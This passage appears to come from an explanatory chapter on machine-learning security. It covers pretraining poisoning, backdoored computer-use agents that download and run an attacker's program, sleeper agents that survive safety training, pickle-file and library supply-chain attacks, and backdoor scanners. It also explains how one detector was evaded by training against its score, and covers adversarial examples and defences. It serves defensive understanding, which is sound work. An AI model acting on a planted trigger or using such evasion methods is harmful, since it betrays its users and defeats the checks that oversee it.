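Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of up to 4 billion weights. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action at least once.

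With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent took the action on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in normal use, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. So a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, but 0.1% of this collection is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, in a single run, and the rate fell to 1.4%, against 20.0% for one run at 0.1%. Because 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that produced gibberish in the earlier study, and the effect was much weaker, the figure of 250 should not be applied to harmful actions. The experiment also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters for harmful actions, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

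There is also evidence that other kinds of poisoning do not depend on a fixed number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to make models favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and found that the percentage of poisoned examples decided the result. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000.

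The trigger may explain the difference. A general preference shows up in many kinds of answers, so clean examples keep correcting it, but they rarely affect a rule about a rare phrase. This would fit the finding by Halder and colleagues that general damage grows with the share of poisoned data. Nobody has tested the explanation across all these attacks, so for now an engineer should ask about both numbers.

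### Comments, mazes and faulty code

Planting text in a collection takes more than putting it online, because developers discard most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much comment spam would get through. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages and multiplied three probabilities:

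0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed with about 0.13% of them. Wikipedia supplies a smaller share, 0.067%, of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text.

At this rate, it would take roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But the comparison with the 2025 study makes the attack look easier than it is, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain only a few percent as much poisoned text as the earlier study's documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish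 attacks but left about two-thirds of planted false claims. Models that had learned a planted preference for one company over another lost most of it when Graf and colleagues trained them to follow instructions. Larger models kept less of the preference, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger with model size.

Some people already plant bad data on the open web in protest. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that website owners use against crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. A "tarpit" traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and a service called Poison Fountain feeds it text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a filtered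 collection that developers use for training.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind, so the find is new, but Zhang and colleagues do not show that the pages harmed any model. The backdoor study's count of 250 doesn't apply to these 564 pages, because they don't all train a model to give the same response to the same trigger. They can only do general damage, and they are a tiny share of an archive of billions of pages.

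### Corrupted labels

Many datasets need human labellers, who can be attackers too. McGraw and colleagues imagine a labeller who marks every tank in a satellite photograph as two tanks. Large models cope well with random labelling mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but an attacker can make concentrated mistakes that don't.

Suppose borrowers with exactly three missed payments make up 4% of the bank's records, and all of them defaulted. An attacker relabels slightly more than half of them as "repaid", which is just over 2% of all the records. A model that can treat this group separately and makes as few errors as possible on the records will now predict repayment for the whole group, and so misjudge 4% of applicants. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) proves more generally that if a developer can tolerate a certain error rate, poisoning slightly more than half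 that share of the data may be enough to exceed it. This is a worst case. The bank's own model has two weights, so it can't single out one group this neatly, and a simple model is harder to mislead in this way.

### Systems that keep learning

Suppose a fraud detector keeps learning while in use. It blocks any card purchase above three times the customer's running average, and updates the average after each purchase that it allows:

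new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × purchase

A customer who usually spends $50 has a limit of $150. A thief with her card spends exactly the limit each time, which raises the average by 20%, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. After ten purchases the limit is about $929, and the detector has blocked nothing. A frozen copy of the original detector would have stopped the second purchase, at $180. It would also stop an honest customer who had begun to spend more, which is why the bank wanted a detector that adapts.

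The best-known case of users influencing a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay. The company released it in March 2016, took it down within a day because of its racist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. But users could tell Tay to repeat what they wrote, so some of the worst messages did not come from learning. Tay is therefore weaker evidence about continual learning than its fame suggests, though it shows how quickly strangers will test a system that uses what they write.

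Freezing the model's weights removes the immediate risk, but a slower version of it returns if the developer later retrains the model on logs of what users typed. The thief then has to wait for the next version, which gives the developer time to inspect the logs.

### When models train on model output

Training data can also deteriorate without an attacker, when models learn from the published mistakes of earlier models. In McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), McGraw calls this recursive pollution and compares it to the howl of a guitar held too close to its amplifier. He regards any collection of web text from after 2021 as suspect.

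The extreme result is model collapse, in which each generation of models loses more of the variety in the original data, starting with rare things. Suppose one training sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion writes a thousand sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences won't learn about the disease, and neither will a model trained only on its output. McGraw cites work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained language models on the output of earlier ones and saw them get worse over the generations.

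Critics dispute the assumption that each model trains only on the previous model's output. Developers usually keep their old data and add to it, so in the example the original sentences would still mention the disease. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that errors kept growing when generated data replaced real data, but stayed within a limit when generated data was added to the real data.

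The critics seem right about total collapse, at least for a developer who has kept text from before language models were common. They have a weaker answer to McGraw's complaint about false statements, because a developer who keeps all the data also keeps the false ones. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to look for loops in their data and avoid them. That is practical for a bank, which can mark the letters its own model drafted and leave them out of the next training set. It is much harder with text from the open web, where few pages carry such a mark.

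### What the safeguards stop

The usual safeguards work at different points, and each has a gap that an attacker can use.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records: where each item came from, when, and who labelled it | Data from unknown or unsuitable sources | Bad data from a trusted source |
| Content hashes: short fingerprints that change if a file changes | Changes made after someone recorded the hash | Poison that was there from the start |
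| Filtering | Spam, obvious nonsense and extreme values | Poison that looks like good data |
| Trusted holdout data: a clean test set, stored separately | General damage, and errors on the kinds of input in the set | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the set |
| Rollback: restoring an earlier dataset and model | Further harm from poisoning that someone has noticed | Poisoning that nobody has noticed, or that is older than the oldest copy |

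Hashes are the most exact of these defenses, and they would have defeated the expired-domain attack. Six of the image collections in the 2023 study now publish them. But a hash check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as pictures that a website has shrunk. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found that 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who insisted on a match would lose 1.8 million pictures, most of them probably harmless. Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, because the snapshot itself contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Of the edits that moderators eventually reverse, about 50% are reversed within five minutes and 90% within a day, according to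 their figures.

Filters for training data mostly check the form of an example rather than whether its content is correct. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, almost the same rate as genuine code (95.0%). Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences that inspect or alter the dataset, and none reliably stopped their attack, even when the filter was a language model given a description of the attack. Some filters have mathematical guarantees, such as the one in *RPP* (2026), which is certain to catch a poisoned example, but only if the trigger changes the example by more than a set amount. Smaller triggers seldom produced a working backdoor in the paper's tests, so this gap may matter less than the gaps in the other filters.

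Testing on holdout data would not have revealed the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned. After pretraining, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the agents almost never took the harmful action. A team that trains on web text therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing on clean inputs. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run.

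Rolling back a dataset requires a saved earlier version. McGraw and colleagues advise putting datasets under version control, as programmers do with code. If the bank learns in June that a clerk has been relabelling defaulters since March, it can restore February's records, check and add the later ones, and retrain its two-weight model in seconds. The developer of a large language model would first have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, then pay for another training run.

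## Where do the model and its software come from?

Few companies pay for a training run of that size. Most download a model that somebody else trained, or rent one over the internet, and import a lot of other people's software with it. If the bank picks an open model for its replies to complaints, its engineers will have brought in most of the items in this table before the model writes a reply.

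| Import | What it is | What an attacker gains by tampering with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weights that someone else trained | Hidden behaviour in every product built on it |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that specialises a base model | Hidden behaviour in every product that adds it |
| Dataset | Examples for fine-tuning or testing | Influence over what the model learns, or a test that misses its faults |
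| Tokenizer | A table that turns text into numbers for the model, and back | Text that the model misreads, or answers that change on the way out |
| Loading code | The program that rebuilds a model from its files | Control of the computer at the moment of loading |
| Libraries | Packages of ready-made code | Whatever the application can reach, such as passwords and customer records |
| Serving software | The program that takes requests and runs the model | Control of the server, including all prompts and answers |
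| Hosted interface | A vendor's model, reached over the internet | Every prompt the bank sends, and the power to change the answers |

An attacker can tamper with a model either by adding malicious code to its files or by training harmful behaviour into its weights, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Malware scanners look for the code but can't find the behaviour, because a poisoned model's weights are numbers like those of any other model.

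### Model files that run code

Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, a file format built into the language. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions tell Python to look up a function by name and call it, which legitimate files need to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can name a function that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control.

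Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them, and the loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot insert one.

A download often contains more than weights, though. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, could run Python code from a model's repository when the server started, without checking the setting that allows or forbids such code. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Converting the weights to safetensors would not have helped, because the code was in a separate file.

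The format also doesn't affect what the model has learned. If a dishonest clerk's relabelling has lowered the loan model's weight for missed payments from 0.5 to 0.2, a safetensors file will still store 0.2.

### How many files are unsafe?

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed about 16,700 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files, judging by file extensions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, using the hub's scan results and loading most of the unscanned files in isolation to check them. *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier survey included older ones, so the difference doesn't mean that pickle use fell by four-fifths. New models have probably moved to safer formats while people continue to download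 the old ones.

Most pickle files are harmless. The hub had scan results for 8,859 of the files that Qin and colleagues found, and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers counted even the 21 "unsafe" files as harmless when they later tested scanners, so the survey contains no confirmed case of malware in a popular recent repository. However, scanners can miss malware, and an attacker's upload may never reach 1,000 downloads. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads grew fivefold in a year. That is worrying, but a team can't tell from it how likely its next download is to be malicious.

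Scanners can flag harmless files and miss malicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). Another scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms but missed every example of an attack that Qin and colleagues discovered. In that attack, a file first changes a lookup table so that a later reference that looks harmless leads to a dangerous function.

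The scanner DITTO follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and considers how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. DITTO's developers assembled the benchmark themselves, so files from other attackers may evade the scanner. At that false-alarm rate, the 9,544 pickle files in the developers' survey would produce about 67 false alarms. If ten of the files were malicious, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

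A restricted loader refuses any function that is not on an approved list, so nobody has to judge each file. PyTorch, the main toolkit for building models, now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) held a model this loader would reject. Some libraries switch it off so that their models will load, which leaves users depending on scanners again. PickleBall, the researchers' alternative, builds a separate approved list for each library from its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, so users would still need another way to open about one harmless model in five.

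### Why a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Suppose a small bank fine-tunes a loan model it got from someone else. The model has a third input, which is 1 if the application contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. An attacker has set the weight for this input to −3.

score = (0.5 × missed payments) + (2 × debt share) − (3 × phrase present)

Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. None of the bank's records contains the phrase, so the third input is always 0 and its weight stays at −3, however many records the bank uses. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the third input is also 0 for every test applicant and so doesn't affect the score. But an applicant who would otherwise score 1.8 scores −1.2 if he writes the phrase on his form, and he gets the loan.

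In a language model, the weights that produce a backdoor are also used for other tasks, so fine-tuning can accidentally disrupt the backdoor. This may be why further training on clean data slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor from a model. In a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models with deliberate backdoors, and put them through several kinds of safety training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived, and training the models on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method that made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger, in the models its developers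 tested.

Fine-tuning a model can itself activate a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues mentioned in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A bank that tested such a model thoroughly and then fine-tuned it would have run its tests before the backdoor was active.

### Searching for the trigger

To use the Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, engineers need the model's files, but they don't have to guess the trigger or the harm. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers' poisoned models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore gives a model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Some of the output is poisoned training data, including the trigger.

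The scanner then collects the recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A string is suspicious if it makes the model nearly ignore the rest of the prompt and produce much more predictable output that differs from what it would normally write. An approximate trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

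*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which comes out differently each time. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

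The scanner also needs a trigger that the model can be made to recite. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording leaks much less, although the complete scanner was not tested. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried an easier task in which they already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

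*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned model, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Every fine-tune amplifies some tokens, so the method compares these scores with those of at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base. One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method picked "ledger" from 49,152 possible tokens.

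In tests on two small models, the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score as a penalty during the poisoned training. The method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. A more basic limit, for a team worried about its supplier, is that the method relies on a trusted base model, so it can expose what a fine-tuner added but not what was there before.

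Khilar also cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of those weights will find. The proofs don't cover backdoors that an attacker has to teach through poisoned data. A clean scan is decent evidence that a model has no simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, but very weak evidence that it has no backdoor planted by a supplier who knows how the scanner works.

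### Two bad releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library and gateway that lets a program use hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, an attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company suspects that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had begun with an attack on Trivy five days earlier.

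The two versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) reports that they were quarantined at 13:38, three hours after the upload. The company tells anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 that day to check, and the longer period is safer to use. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. The OECD marks that summary as AI-generated, so its figures are best read as a rough indication of scale.

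Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because the image "pins" its dependencies, meaning that it lists the exact version of each package to install. People who had asked for the newest version did not have this protection. Some of them may not have known they used LiteLLM, because another package had installed it.

The company then rebuilt its release process, with isolated environments and signed images. The March attacker had uploaded packages without going through the normal release process, but on 21 October the rebuilt process itself "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM (2026). This version also stole credentials, and it loaded tools for running the attacker's code remotely.

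Both were ordinary software failures, and the same methods would work against a charting library. LiteLLM may be a more attractive target than most, because a gateway to many models tends to hold the API keys for all of them.

### A video that could take over a server

Another flaw in vLLM became public on 2 February 2026. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers don't know where it is. When vLLM received a broken image, it returned an error message containing a memory address. This reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8, according to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. The attacker could then send a link to a malicious video. A bug in the decoding software let the video's data overflow the memory reserved for it, which allowed the attacker to run commands on the server.

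By default, vLLM required no password or key, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Orca Security (2026) knew of no confirmed attack that used the flaw, and version 0.14.1 fixed it. This was also an ordinary software failure. Web servers have had trouble for decades with faulty media decoders and error messages that reveal too much, and the attack didn't depend on anything the model had learned. The bank could have avoided it by serving a text-only model, which is all it needs to answer letters.

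### Pins, signatures and questions for suppliers

Pinning an earlier version of LiteLLM protected users in both March and October, but pinning vLLM 0.14.0 would have kept the video flaw. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes promptly but wait a few days before taking routine updates, since both bad LiteLLM releases came to light within a day. Engineers should also pin the exact revision of a downloaded model, because a publisher can replace the weights without changing the name.

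Importing fewer packages is safer still. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the Python package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM uses Mistral's models but was unaffected because its code calls Mistral's service directly instead of loading the package.

Signing lets a user check where a model came from. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models of any size or format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The publisher's software computes hashes of the model's files and signs them. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher. The check fails if someone altered the weights after signing, but it still succeeds if the publisher planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned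 data, so the user needs separate evidence that the model behaves well.

Engineers who must open a pickle file they don't trust can do it on a machine or in a container with no network connection and no stored passwords. They can then save the weights as safetensors. Malicious code in the pickle file might still run, but it would have nothing worth stealing and no easy way to send data out.

A bill of materials lists the components in software and their versions. For a model, it should also name the base model, the adapters and the datasets. A bank with such lists could have searched them in March for the two affected versions of LiteLLM and found every system that used them, including those where another package had installed LiteLLM. However, the lists can be wrong or out of date. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, promotes tamper-proof records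 of this kind. A signature would reveal later changes to a record, but it would not show that the record was accurate when the supplier signed it.

With a hosted model, the bank has no files to hash or scan. Besides asking about the training data, it can ask which base model the vendor started from and whether the model can change without notice. It can ask how the vendor looked for backdoors and what kinds of trigger that search would miss. It should also ask who can publish a release, whether one stolen password would be enough to do so, and how quickly customers would hear about a compromise. The answers are useful but not proof. In September 2026, for example, LiteLLM could have truthfully told any customer that it signed its images and had recently rebuilt its release process.

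## Can a crafted input make the model err?

Even with clean training data and untampered files, a model gets some inputs wrong, and an attacker can search for them. A loan applicant who hides half his debts is a crude example. Researchers have mostly studied subtler attacks, in which the attacker changes an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

Let f be the model, x an input it handles correctly, and δ the attacker's change. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if

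f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), and no element of δ is larger than ε

where ε is a limit fixed in advance. In a digital photograph, each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and a common limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 8 steps. Other researchers limit the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. A model may resist changes of 4/255 and fail at 8/255, so a claim that a model is "robust" means little without the limit.

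### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and accepts anything with a total score above 0. One input scores +5. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every value that has a negative weight by 0.06. Each change lowers the score by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, so the new score is

5 − (1,000 × 0.006) = −1

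and the model rejects the input. None of the changes matters much alone, but all 1,000 push the same way. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.19 (0.006 × √1,000). The number of inputs matters too. Changing both inputs of the bank's loan model by 0.06 lowers the score by at most 0.06 × (0.5 + 2) = 0.15, which doesn't help an applicant who scores 1.8. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

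A deep network passes an image through many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others instead of on a fixed weight. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such networks are still close enough to linear for the arithmetic of a linear model to apply. Their attack uses the gradient in place of the weights and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, a network trained to classify handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, although people can read them easily.

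The attack's success doesn't prove that the explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation by examining how networks behave between an image and its altered copy. If it were right, the networks would be linear over that short distance, but they were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The 1,000-input example therefore helps explain why small changes can add up, but it is a poor guide to how a deep network responds to them. Stronger attacks account for this nonlinearity by taking several small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

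### Attackers who cannot see the weights

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, while one with black-box access has only inputs and outputs to work from, which may still be enough. The method that recovers the loan model's two weights when the bank's website displays exact scores would take about 1,000 queries on the 1,000-input classifier.

The attacker can also craft the input without querying the target, by building or downloading another model for the same task and attacking that, then submit the result to the target. This works because models that learn the same task from similar data often have similar weaknesses. Suppose 95% of the weights in the attacker's own linear model have the same sign as the target's. Then 950 of the changes lower the target's score and 50 raise it, so the score falls by 900 × 0.006 = 5.4, from 5 to −0.4. If only 90% of the signs match,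 the score falls by 4.8, and the attack fails unless the attacker makes larger changes.

Transfer between real networks is also partial. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their digit network misclassified 40.9% of the images altered to fool a second, differently trained network, less than half its error rate on images altered to fool it directly. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a fuller explanation of transfer. They argued that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. Different networks learn the same patterns, so an attacker who alters them can fool several networks at once.

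### Stickers on road signs

Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't control the light, distance or angle at which a camera sees it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but most of the early work used academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed the stickers using two public machine-learning models, hoping the attacks would transfer to the cars. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph.

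Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, and the attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked on these cars. Three runs can miss an attack that works occasionally, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all three runs 42% of the time (0.75³). The tests also covered only slow driving in good light.

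Wang and colleagues think part of the reason is that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, even if it has been out of sight for a minute. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 90% of a car's detection attempts, and the car makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that it misses the sign every time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same memory makes fake signs more effective, because a car that is fooled in only 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of being fooled at least once. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it.

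### Training on altered images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while training it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical recipe:

1. Take a training image and add a small random change.
2. Calculate the gradient, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the model's error.
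3. Move any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and return to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its error on the altered image, keeping the original label.

Developers repeat this over the whole dataset, so the attacks change as the model does. They aim to find the weights that give the lowest average error when every image has undergone its worst permitted change. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

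The linear example shows what the training achieves and why it can reduce accuracy. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 inputs are weakly informative and together contribute 1 of the 5 points. If training sets their weights to zero, the score falls to 4, but the attacker can now lower it by only 3 because changing those 500 inputs has no effect. The worst score is therefore 1, which the model still accepts. However, those 500 inputs carried some information, and without it the model will get some ordinary cases wrong.

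Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on deliberate attacks. In the 2014 study, adversarial training cut the digit network's error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while a network trained with random changes of the same size still got 86.2% wrong. But adversarial training doesn't guarantee correct answers, even for changes within the limit. The ten rounds find a damaging change, but it may not be the worst one, and a better attack may find another. This is one reason many published defences later failed.

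The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same set of attacks on each defended model and compares the models by robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with undefended ones. The table gives its figures for the most robust model on three collections of photographs.

| Collection | Limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model on ordinary images |
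|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (larger pictures, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Defence clearly improves accuracy under attack. In a late 2020 copy of the leaderboard, an undefended CIFAR-10 model has 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under attack, while the most robust model has 65.87% under attack. Bunzel's comparison includes no model newer than 2024, so it may miss later progress.

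The last column exaggerates how much accuracy defence takes away, because the best undefended models often differ in design from the defended ones. Where Bunzel could compare networks of identical design, defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include old and weak defences.

More computing power probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, the human level, and that reaching it with current methods would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years. That is a long extrapolation from much smaller training runs. They also showed altered images to people in a small study, and estimated that about a tenth no longer looked like their original label. Such images are faults in the test, so 100% is the wrong target.

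### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that no attack exists within a certain distance of an input, whereas adversarial training makes attacks harder to find. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version of randomised smoothing in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the range of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new ranges mostly overlap and a large majority can't become a minority.

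If a share p of all possible noisy copies (more than half) would give the winning answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change shorter than

R = σ × z(p)

can alter the result. Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. For the 1,000-input classifier, noise with σ = 1 spreads the scores around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.16. About 94.3% of the copies score above 0, which gives R ≈ 1.58. The attacker's change of 0.06 to every input has a length of 0.06 × √1,000 ≈ 1.90, so it falls outside the guarantee. A change of 0.05 to every input has a length of 1.58 and brings the score exactly to 0, so for a linear model the guarantee extends as far as it possibly could.

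In practice the system has to estimate p from a sample. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, R rises to 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computing increases R by only about half.

The noise also lowers accuracy, because it hides detail the model needs. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models classified 67% of ordinary images correctly. For 49%, its answer was both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of length up to 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that length could move one colour value by half its range. Spread evenly over all 150,000 values, it would move each by about a third of one brightness step, far less than the 4/255 in the ImageNet row of the table. Smoothing guarantees only that an answer stays the same within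 the limit, not that it is right, and a sticker or a rotated photograph can easily exceed that limit.

### Jailbreaks have no small limit

A jailbreak is an input that a user crafts to make a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Users may invent a role for the model to play, spread a request over a long conversation, or add a string of apparent gibberish. (Text that a third party plants for the model to read is a different problem, because there the user may be the victim.)

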